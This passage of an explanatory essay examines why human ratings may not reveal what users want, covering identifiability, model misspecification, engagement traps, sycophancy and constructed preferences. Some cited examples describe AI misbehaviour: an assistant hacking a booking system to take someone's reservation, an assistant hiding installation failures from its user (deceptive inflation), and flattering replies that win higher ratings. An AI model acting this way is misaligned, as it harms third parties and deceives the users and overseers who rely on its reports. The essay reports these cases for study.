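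Armstrong uses a small example to show that even complete knowledge of how an agent works may not reveal its goals. The agent presses one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then presses a different button. Its goal may be to press the first button, and the switch forces it to stop. It may instead have always wanted to press the second button, and the switch frees it to do so. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. Similarly, suppose a user rates humorous stories 7 until a friend calls the jokes lowbrow, and rates them 5 after that. The friend may have shamed the user into hiding a real liking, freed them from having to be polite, or changed their taste.

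In other cases, knowing how someone reached a decision would help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has strong cards and decides to call. She may want to win her opponent's money and have calculated that her hand is probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same move. We could tell which goal she had by following her reasoning, but only if we knew what each step in her brain stood for.

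### Telling mistakes from preferences

Suppose a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the user would do in every situation, including how they would rate any story at any hour, after any sequence of other stories. The system could predict ratings perfectly, but it would still have to decide which entries in the table are mistakes.

For example, the table might show that a user gives a humorous story a 7 when they read it alone and a 9 when they read it after three dull ones. The dull stories may have inflated the 9. Alternatively, the user may have forgotten how good humorous stories are, and the contrast may have corrected a rating that had been too low. Both explanations predict the same table, so we can't use predictive accuracy to choose between them.

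The choice of assumptions about the rater matters because a system that infers preferences is usually meant to do better than copy the user's behavior, which reflects politeness and bad moods as well as taste. The system has to discard some of that behavior, and its account of the user's mistakes determines which parts it discards. A good account of human mistakes may be as hard to write as a complete model of human behavior.

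A crude account of the rater can be good enough in narrow tasks. Someone choosing between two pictures probably picks the one they like, apart from the occasional slip, so a system can treat the slips as random noise that averages out. The 9 for the restaurant advice was a different kind of mistake, which averaging would not remove.

### Using what we already know about people

Most people who saw the table of three users would immediately reject the backward reader. Rating scales usually have labels, and someone who hated humorous stories would be unlikely to keep returning for more.

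Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly work out what others want and when they are being irrational, and that they often agree with one another. Since the impossibility result applies to human observers as well as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behavior alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A system with the right assumptions could therefore learn a great deal from ratings, and the practical importance of the argument depends on how many explanations of the ratings remain after we apply our ordinary knowledge.

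We know that many people laugh at jokes they don't find funny, but not whether our user is one of them, so ordinary knowledge doesn't rule out the polite reader. In harder cases, we also lack shared assumptions to rely on. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle in decision-making. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

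AI models have now learned much of this ordinary knowledge from text. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalls an old worry that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a carefully built house of cards. She no longer expects this mistake, because Google's Gemini knows that the person probably cares about the house of cards. Her concern is that models aren't trained to act on this knowledge. Developers still learn a reward from human feedback and train the model to maximize it, so a model could know that a user rates its jokes highly only to be polite and still learn to write more of them.

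Developers could instead ask the model what people want. Dragan considers this promising, but she showed a model that answered "yes" to a moral question when asked for only a yes or no, and "no" when also asked to explain. One example from 2024 is weak evidence about current models. Even a consistent model would need evidence about a particular user to judge whether that user was being polite.

We could also study a rater's habits on a task where we already know the right answer. Suppose the schoolteacher marks spelling tests out of 10 and gives a flawless one an 8. We then know that she withholds two points from perfect work, and we can take that into account when we read her story ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an early attempt to learn planners with supervision, which starts by assuming that people are close to rational, and they call it promising.

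This method assumes that rating habits carry over from one task to another. The teacher may be stricter about spelling than about stories, and spelling tests wouldn't show whether she rates jokes higher out of politeness. We can partly test the assumption, for example by checking whether she also takes two points off perfect arithmetic tests. We can't check her story ratings this way, because we have no independent measure of how much she likes a story.

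### Good predictions from a wrong model

A system that has to make assumptions about its users can be misled if those assumptions are false. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the real process, and mis-specified if no setting does. Given unlimited data, the settings that predict best are the true ones if the model is well-specified and meets technical conditions that exclude cases like our three users. If the model is mis-specified, the settings that predict best can give a false picture of whatever it is supposed to uncover.

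In Steinhardt's example, a model uses people's purchases to infer how much they value different drinks. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model might attribute the change in preference to something else that happens to vary with temperature. It might also treat the variation as noise and move its estimates of the drinks' values closer together, so that random fluctuations can explain why people keep switching.

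A story generator could make the same error. Suppose a user reads humorous stories equally often in the evening and the morning, and honestly rates them 8 in the evening and 4 in the morning. A model that ignores the time of day will predict a rating of 6. That is its best single prediction, but it describes a mild liking that the user never has. If the user then starts reading only in the morning, every prediction will be two points too high.

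Steinhardt also describes a straight line fitted to part of a curve. For example, a user's liking for a story might be 3 with no jokes, 5.5 with one joke per page and 7 with two. A straight line fitted to these points is within about a third of a point of each, and it rises by 2 for each additional joke per page. But liking may peak at three jokes per page and fall back to 3 at six. More ratings of stories with two jokes per page or fewer would make the slope of the line more precise without revealing the peak. This error is especially dangerous for a system that generates its own content, because the system can easily write a story with six jokes per page.

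Steinhardt and Evans apply the point to inferring what people want from what they do. They warn that a model of a person can be wrong about which actions were available to them, what they knew, or what long-term plans they had. Dragan gives an example in which a user lacks information. The user asks an AI model to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI model hacks into the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees that they have a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. If we assume that the user knew what happened, we would infer that they approve of stealing reservations.

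In another example, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. They compare two models that infer how much she cares about finishing. One assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overweight immediate costs. A rational person would either do the task on the first day or never do it. After six days of waiting, the rational model therefore assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task, while the other model never assigns a high probability to this. When Alice finally finishes, the rational model treats everything she did as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it began.

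Steinhardt and Evans show that a model can predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about what they want. Suppose somebody does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring work will predict their behavior correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal could be 100% accurate, but a few small errors elsewhere would bring it below 99%. Choosing between the models by accuracy alone would then mean choosing the wrong one.

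Similarly, our user might rate jokes politely when their name is attached to the rating and honestly when it isn't. If one rating in a hundred is anonymous, a model that treats the polite ratings as the user's real taste will still predict the other 99 correctly. The error would barely affect the model's score on a test with held-out ratings, such as the one Raj used, but the system would be writing stories for a taste the user doesn't have.

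Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behavior contains details that a model with the right goal could predict. For example, a person who does boring work to reach a goal does it differently from somebody who enjoys it. They find this reasonable but point to the history of language modeling, where simple models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reason to believe in that structure. This is only an analogy, and it doesn't show how often wrong models of people's preferences predict behavior better in practice.

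Steinhardt suggests judging a model by how well it predicts behavior in many different situations, including ones an experimenter has deliberately changed. For our user, this could mean asking for more anonymous ratings. If a difference in preference would affect what the user does in any of those situations, the model has to get that difference right. Steinhardt admits it is unclear how to train a model this way, because we don't usually observe what would have happened in other situations.

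### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues give a precise test for when ambiguity about the reward function is harmless. They treat a data source as a function f, where f(R) is the data we would eventually collect if the true reward function were R. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. They represent the intended use of the data, such as choosing which story to write, as another function, g. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂).

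As long as the user might be the backward reader, the system can't safely pick even one favorite story. If ordinary knowledge rules out the backward reader, only the humor lover and the polite reader remain. The humorous short story is the humor lover's favorite and ties for the polite reader's favorite, so writing it is safe in either case. But if the system has to choose between the humorous long story and the plain short one, the ambiguity is harmful, because the two readers prefer different stories. The same ratings can therefore be good enough for one decision and not for another. When they aren't good enough, a system may still be able to limit the harm, as Lazzati and Metelli propose.

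Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything we compute from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source. Averaging ratings, correcting them for how harshly each rater scores, or fitting a reward model to them can make them easier to use, but without new assumptions or evidence, none of these can distinguish between two preferences that would have produced the same ratings.

Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, found an ambiguity of this kind in Community Notes, the system that X (formerly Twitter) uses to decide which fact-checking notes to show beneath posts. Volunteers rate the notes, and X's software tries to separate the quality of a note from the politics of the people who rated it. In a simplified version of its model,

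rating = quality + (reviewer's ideology × note's leaning)

Negative numbers stand for the left and positive numbers for the right. Suppose note A has a quality of 0.8 and a leaning of −1, while note B has a quality of 0.6 and a leaning of +1. A reviewer with an ideology of −0.5 rates note A at 0.8 + (−0.5)(−1) = 1.30.

Now subtract 1 from every reviewer's ideology and add each note's leaning to its quality. Note A's quality becomes 0.8 − 1 = −0.20, and note B's becomes 0.6 + 1 = 1.60. The same reviewer now has an ideology of −1.5 and gives note A a rating of −0.20 + (−1.5)(−1), which is still 1.30. None of the other ratings change either:

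| Original ideology | Shifted ideology | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.20 | 2.60 |

Note A is better in the original version and note B is better in the shifted one. The two versions differ in which reviewer counts as neutral, since the shift moves the zero point to someone whose original ideology was 1. The ratings stay the same because (q + γv) + (u − γ)v = q + uv, where q is the note's quality, v is its leaning, u is the reviewer's ideology and γ is the size of the shift. In this example, any shift greater than 0.1 reverses the order of the notes. Gamba and colleagues prove that for any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses their order, so no method that uses only ratings can always recover which note is better.

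The software still produces a ranking because its penalty on large estimates favors one version over the others. In this example, equal penalties on quality and ideology shift the zero point by about 0.26, which is enough to put the worse note first. Gamba and colleagues ran simulations in which the average reviewer had an ideology of 2. When they changed only the balance between the two penalties, their estimate of the shift went from 1.69 to 0.04. The choice of penalties therefore helps determine whose politics count as neutral.

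The ranking can be accurate if the reviewers are balanced. In a simulation by Gamba and colleagues, when the average reviewer was neutral, the software's ten highest-ranked notes had a combined quality less than 1% below the best possible. When the average reviewer was 2 points to the left or right, the shortfall was about 21%. They could measure this only because they had set the true qualities themselves.

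The shift changes only the number that the platform calls quality, not any reviewer's predicted ratings. The change in quality matters to X, which has to choose one set of notes for everybody, but it would matter much less to a system that writes stories for individual users. Suppose a story's general appeal replaces quality, its humor replaces leaning, and a user's taste for humor replaces ideology. We could then add a point to the appeal of every humorous story and subtract a point from every user's taste for humor without changing any user's total for any story, so the system would write the same stories. The ambiguity would be harmful only if someone used the appeal scores by themselves, for example to publish a list of the best stories regardless of taste.

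Predicting the rating is sometimes enough. A website that only needs to show each visitor the score they will probably give a story can treat the humor lover, the polite reader and the backward reader as the same person. But a system that uses the same predictions to decide what to write will keep sending jokes to the polite reader, who will keep rating them 7.

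## The view that ratings record momentary approval, not interest

Suppose a device could measure exactly how much a user likes an output at the moment of rating. It would correct the schoolteacher's 7 to a 9 and remove the two points that the polite reader adds for jokes. It would leave the investor's 9 for the restaurant advice unchanged, because the investor really was delighted.

Researchers who hold this view accept that a system can measure liking, u, perhaps quite well, but they think it should infer interest, w, instead.

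What a user likes can differ from what is in their interest for several reasons. The user may react on impulse and reconsider later, the output may have consequences that appear only after the rating, or the user may not know a fact that would change their mind. Time to think would help with impulsive reactions, but users still wouldn't know about later consequences or what the system did out of their sight.

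### Impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan introduce their model of online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. The model is about engagement, meaning how much people consume in a session, not ratings.

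The model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats System 2's preferences as what the user actually wants.

Suppose a system writes a serial one chapter at a time and ends some chapters on a cliffhanger. System 2 decides whether to start reading, knowing that system 1 may keep the user there too long. After each chapter, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Each chapter also has probability p of hooking system 1, which makes the user start the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 takes control, and the user leaves if system 2 no longer wants more.

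While system 2 is interested, a chapter is worth v to it on average. Once it has had enough, further chapters are worth nothing. Every chapter also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing, such as sleeping. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) chapters on average, and system 1 then keeps the user reading for another p/(1 − p). This gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

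If the expected utility would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is one half:

| Probability of hooking system 1 (p) | Expected chapters read | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that counts only the chapters a user reads sees steady improvement as it adds cliffhangers, until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, engagement always peaks at the point where the user's utility reaches zero.

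Longer sessions can also mean higher utility. Without cliffhangers, raising q from one half to two thirds lengthens the average session from two chapters to three and raises utility from 4 to 6. The platform therefore can't tell from an average of three chapters whether utility is 6 or 3.

Cliffhangers may also make the chapters better. Suppose v rises steadily from 3 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 1. Utility then climbs from 4 with no cliffhangers to 5 when p is 0.5 and falls back to 4 when p is 0.75, while sessions get longer throughout.

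Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most useful, it must hook system 1 more often, hold system 2's interest for longer while offering less value per item, or both. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If no content is very likely to hook system 1 and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement gives the user nearly the best possible result.

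### From reading sessions to ratings

The formulas don't apply to ratings, because a rater has to stop and judge. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using satisfaction surveys as a check on engagement, and they treat the answers as estimates, perhaps noisy, of system 2's utility.

This probably puts too much trust in quick ratings. A user who taps 9 on the last line of a cliffhanger may be reporting system 1's reaction. If many ratings are like this, a system whose average rating rises has the platform's problem, because either better writing or more cliffhangers could have caused the rise. We can't tell from the model how common such ratings are.

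Even a careful rater, asked how good a chapter was, will rate the chapter and not the sleep they gave up to read it, so the rating leaves out W, the value of what they gave up. A chapter worth 3 is worth reading on a free evening but not in place of something worth 4, and an honest reader could give it the same rating both times. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they wanted to spend and comparing this with the time they did spend. In the table, when p is 0.5, the user wanted to read two chapters and read three. They warn against simply minimizing this difference, since users who never visit have no time spent there to regret.

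Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, collected repeated ratings in a setting where first impressions might mislead. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to create different versions. Some were designed to build a relationship with the user and used humor, simulated emotion and claims about their own lives, while others were cold and formal.

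In the first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Participants also became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, and four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use for training, overstate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behavior in the long term.

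The later ratings also measured liking, so this experiment mostly shows that liking fades, not that people reject on reflection what they had liked. But immediately after the same conversations, participants also rated how helpful the chatbot was, and the relationship-seeking versions had no significant advantage. Participants could therefore distinguish an engaging chatbot from a useful one, so some of the gap between u and w may come from asking users only whether they enjoyed something.

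### Consequences that come after the rating

A user asks an assistant whether someone who is slow to answer messages might still be interested in them, and the assistant replies that the person is probably just busy. The user keeps asking over several weeks and gets a similar answer each time. This example comes from *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers should optimize some AI models for users' long-term well-being. None of the replies is unreasonable, and the user might rate each one 8, but together they can keep the user from assessing the relationship honestly.

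Even if users reflected more when rating, this problem would remain, because the harm hasn't happened yet and no single reply causes it. Ratings can even favor the more harmful answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people rated flattering advice about 9% higher, although it made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

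Other consequences are too spread out for users to connect them with any particular answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Members of that group also reported more in-person contact, and in 7.7% of their written answers they mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

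Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. By then, the two-week group also felt more competent and autonomous, a difference that had not been significant when the experiment ended.

These effects are small, and Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in emotional state or broader well-being. Participants also knew whether they were abstaining, which may have influenced their answers. The study didn't collect ratings of individual answers, but it suggests what such ratings could miss. For example, an assistant's instructions for fixing a tap might deserve a 9 and still replace a call the user would have made to their brother.

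A rating can reflect a bad consequence that occurs before the user rates the answer, but users can't mark an answer down for misleading them if they don't know it did. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in feedback on Anthropic's assistant Claude, thumbs-up rates were below average where users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs.

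### What the rater cannot see

A user who asks an assistant to research a question sees the answer but usually not everything the assistant read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes feedback from people who can only partly observe the work they are judging. Its mathematics uses pairwise comparisons, but the central idea applies equally to ratings.

Let s be everything that happened, including what the system did out of sight, and let o be the part that the user sees. After seeing o, the user gives each possible course of events, s′, a probability B(s′ | o). If G(s) is how good the events really were for the user, the user can judge only an average over what might have happened:

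G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

This user wants what is good for them and isn't swayed by politeness or impulse. Apart from random noise, their only limitation is a lack of information. Lang and colleagues show that if the same events always look the same to the user, standard RLHF with unlimited feedback learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G, and so trains the system to do whatever looks best to the user.

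In their main example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and the user reads a log of its work. Suppose a failure with a visible error message is worth 3 to the user, a hidden failure is worth 2 because it is harder to fix, and no attempt is worth 5. If the software doesn't appear in the log, the user can't tell whether the assistant made no attempt or hid a failure. A user who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values this log at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. That is more than the 3 for a visible error, so training rewards the assistant for hiding its failures. It stops rewarding this only if the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above two thirds.

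Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system makes users overestimate its work more, on average, than they would under the best possible behavior, so its work looks better overall.

A suspicious user creates a different problem. Suppose a successful installation is worth 9 and a skipped one is worth 4, and neither leaves a message in the log. A user who thinks the two are equally likely values the silent log at 6.5. The assistant could instead print a long technical record proving that it succeeded. The record is tedious to read, which lowers the value to 8, but that is still more than 6.5. Training therefore favors the long record, although the user would be better off with a successful installation and a short log.

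Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a system leads users to underestimate its work less but leaves them worse off overall. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The main theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the user. Under this assumption, a system that is optimal according to the feedback but not in reality must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a system that is optimal in reality but not according to the feedback.

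If developers knew what users believed about the hidden events, they could include those beliefs in the rater model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. Standard training never found the best behavior, while training that accounted for the user's beliefs found it three times, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Real users' beliefs would be much harder to specify, since they differ from person to person and rarely cover every detail of what a system did.

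Even complete knowledge of these beliefs may not be enough to infer what the user wants. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the user thinks each one is. Users who hate the suppression can give the same feedback as users who don't mind it. The identification problem therefore remains even though we know exactly how the user turns beliefs into feedback.

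### Three meanings of interest

If liking is the wrong target, we have to decide what should replace it. Interest can mean at least three things.

Later satisfaction is how the user feels about an output after living with its results. Informed endorsement is whether the user would approve of it if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Objective benefit is whether it improves the user's health, relationships or other parts of a good life, whatever the user thinks of it. These often agree, as they do about the restaurant investment, but they can also conflict:

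| What happens after the output | Later satisfaction | Informed endorsement | Objective benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writer leaves a steady job on the assistant's advice, becomes poorer and less healthy, and would knowingly choose the same again | High | High | Low |
| A user takes a sensible, well-explained risk and is unlucky | Low | High | Low |
| The assistant confirms a conspiracy theory, and the user happily drops the friends who doubt it | High | Low | Low |
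| The system refuses to write after ten at night, and the user sleeps better but objects even after careful thought | Low | Low | High |

Later satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure, because the system can ask the user. But satisfaction depends partly on luck, and an output can change the person who later judges it. Sharma and colleagues found users who had ended relationships or moved home because of false beliefs that Claude had confirmed. Most of them still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

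Informed endorsement accounts for false beliefs, but nobody can observe it directly because it depends on what the user would think under conditions that may never occur. Sharma and colleagues use a definition of disempowerment that is close to a lack of informed endorsement. Under it, a person is disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. System 2 in the engagement model captures the reflective part of informed endorsement, but reflecting on an experience doesn't supply missing facts.

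Objective benefit has a long history in philosophy. Anderson and colleagues mention Aristotle's idea of flourishing through virtuous action and Martha Nussbaum's emphasis on achieving one's full human potential, without committing to either. Any such standard needs a list of what makes a life go well, and someone other than the user may have written that list.

### The objection from paternalism

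An adult who rates a story 9 has told the system what they like. A system that treats the story as bad for them anyway is treating them like a child. Its developers may also be wrong about what is good for the user, since they know much less about the user's life than the user does, and a company could easily decide that using its product more is in people's true interests. Sharma and colleagues criticize short-term approval but share part of this concern. They argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI model that replaces a user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering them, even when the intent is good.

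One reply is that the standard can be the user's own later judgment. Suppose a reader stays up until two for one more chapter and tells the system the next morning that they wish it had stopped at midnight. If the system ends the next evening's chapter without a cliffhanger, it is following the reader's later judgment over their earlier one, and the developer doesn't need to decide when the reader should go to bed.

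This reply is persuasive when the user has stated the later judgment and keeps returning to it, but weaker when the system has to predict that judgment. The system must choose what to write tonight, before the user has formed tomorrow's judgment, and if the prediction is wrong, it overrules the user based on an opinion they will never hold. A later judgment is also not always wiser, since a tired reader may remember the lost sleep and forget how much they enjoyed the book. Finally, the reply doesn't justify appealing to objective benefit in cases like the ten o'clock cutoff, where the user still objects after thinking it over.

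Anderson and colleagues try to avoid these problems by making the standard optional. They want developers to offer at least one widely available mode optimized for long-term well-being, which users could choose. Users would decide whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. If it disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and users could overrule it or leave the mode. Anderson and colleagues admit that this wouldn't remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels also steer people, and they want audits of them too.

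To judge whether such a mode worked, they would ask consenting users days or weeks later about things like regret, clarity and progress toward their goals. Studies could add established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Developers would use these measures for evaluation first and for training only after validating them.

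Training on them would be difficult because the results arrive late and depend on much besides the conversation. Anderson and colleagues suggest several substitutes. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective. Training a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out would take more resources. Comparing whole conversations by whether they ended in greater clarity or in regret would take the most.

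These measures reflect different meanings of interest. Regret is closest to later satisfaction. A questionnaire about relationships and accomplishment comes closer to objective benefit, although it still relies on self-reports. A mode trained to reduce regret might support the writer's decision to leave a steady job, while one trained to improve health might discourage it. The proposal would let users choose how strongly an assistant challenges them, but developers would still have to decide how to weight each measure.

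## The view that there is often no settled preference to find

The humor lover, the polite reader and the backward reader gave the same ratings for different reasons, but each had a settled opinion of every story before rating it. A fourth reader might laugh twice, find the middle slow, admire the ending and finish the story without forming an overall opinion. When the system asks for a number from 1 to 10, this reader thinks of the laughs and answers 7. An hour later, the same reader might have thought of the slow middle and answered 5.

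Researchers who hold this view think many ratings have no settled preference behind them. In the equation r = g(u(x)) + b(x) + e, they doubt that the reader's liking, u(x), always has a value before the system requests a rating. Where it has none, identifiability is the wrong question, because even unlimited ratings can't determine a liking that didn't exist, though they might show how the reader constructs an answer.

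### Preference reversals

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of gambles that paid about the same on average. In one pair, the safer gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

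The students first chose which gamble in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone who would rather play the safer gamble should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier gamble every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the chance of losing.

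Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of related findings. People's preferences vary with whether they choose, rate or price the options, and people favor a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference influences it.

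Reversals don't prove that the students had no preference, since they may have preferred the safer gamble and the $16 may have distorted their prices. But accepting this explanation means trusting their choices over their prices, and the experiment gives no reason to do so. Ratings of stories could raise the same problem. A user might choose a comedy over a war story for this evening and still rate the war story higher, because being asked for a number makes them think about literary merit.

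### Consistency as a sign of a real preference

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this psychology to the feedback that developers use to train AI models. It starts from a study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions months later. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

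Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. The examples come from PRISM, the collection of chatbot answers that Raj used, and each pair or set of scores comes from one person rating the same answer more than once:

| Kind of response | Example | Scores out of 100 | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
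| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the task or the answer | An answer that only repeated the question | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference: the person has a real view, though it may be unsettled | An answer agreeing with a political opinion | 63, 85 | Train on it |

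Non-attitudes and measurement artifacts carry no information about what the person values. A constructed preference carries some, because it shows which considerations the person found important at the time, but it may not apply in another context.

Ghafouri and colleagues' formal model allows for a person to have no preference, and a single rating is never enough to tell whether they have one. They therefore propose asking again under different conditions. If the preference is genuine, the person should give similar ratings at different times, under equivalent wordings and in different orders of presentation, and these should fit their ratings of related items. The paper suggests treating two ratings on a 100-point scale as consistent if they are within about 15 points of each other.

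Researchers found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated two very similar exchanges, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. They then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also classified each case partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, which is largely why all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes.

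In one of the 44 cases, someone asked for a small story about chicken and dumplings, received advice on writing a cookbook, and rated this answer 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem helpful or seem to ignore the request. The case suggests that people can be unsure how to judge an answer that isn't what they asked for, but it doesn't show whether their taste in stories is unstable.

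One test of the effect of wording used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When the same person rated two prompts that made the same request in different words, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

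In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't just random noise. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the consistent raters may not have had better-formed opinions.

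Consistency is an imperfect sign of a real preference for other reasons too. A user who gives every story a 7 to get past the rating screen is perfectly consistent, and so is the polite reader, whose ratings of jokes are reliably wrong. A first rating may also create the preference that a second one appears to confirm. Kanwal and Tran note that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Our fourth reader might answer 7, conclude that they like this sort of story, and answer 7 again next week.

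### More than one acceptable answer

A person can also have firm opinions that don't single out one best answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Malaysia, where "When did the country become independent?" has two defensible answers. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

In one study, 20 Malaysians judged AI-written answers to questions about local issues such as religion, language and work. Each question had three answers, and three participants marked each answer acceptable or not. They could accept all the answers or none. On 79% of the 107 questions, a majority accepted at least two answers. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would have discarded the others.

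The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 65% of all answers. If each participant had independently accepted each answer with that probability, a majority would have accepted about 72% of answers, and about 80% of questions would have had at least two such answers. Participants also judged each answer only once, so the study can't show whether their opinions were stable. And someone who accepts two answers may still clearly prefer one of them.

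In 70% of cases in the study, a participant accepted more than one answer to a question. A forced choice can hide this, because a user who would happily read either of two stories will still pick one if required to, and the system will record a preference between them.

### When the system creates the taste

Some users have a definite preference each time the system requests a rating, but it changes, so u(x) has one value this evening and another next month. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind and letting the system's actions move the person between states.

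Suppose a system writes one story every evening for ten evenings, and the user's ratings always accurately reflect how much they like each story. At first, the user would rate plain stories 6 and stories full of puns 3. After three evenings of puns, the user acquires a taste for them, and from then on would rate punning stories 9 and plain ones 4.

If the system writes only plain stories, the user's ratings add up to 60. If it writes only puns, they add up to 3 × 3 + 7 × 9 = 72. But this is only one way to measure how well the system satisfied the user's preference:

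| Whose judgment counts | Total for ten plain stories | Total for ten pun stories |
|---|---|---|
| The user on each evening | 60 | 72 |
| The user before the first story | 60 | 30 |
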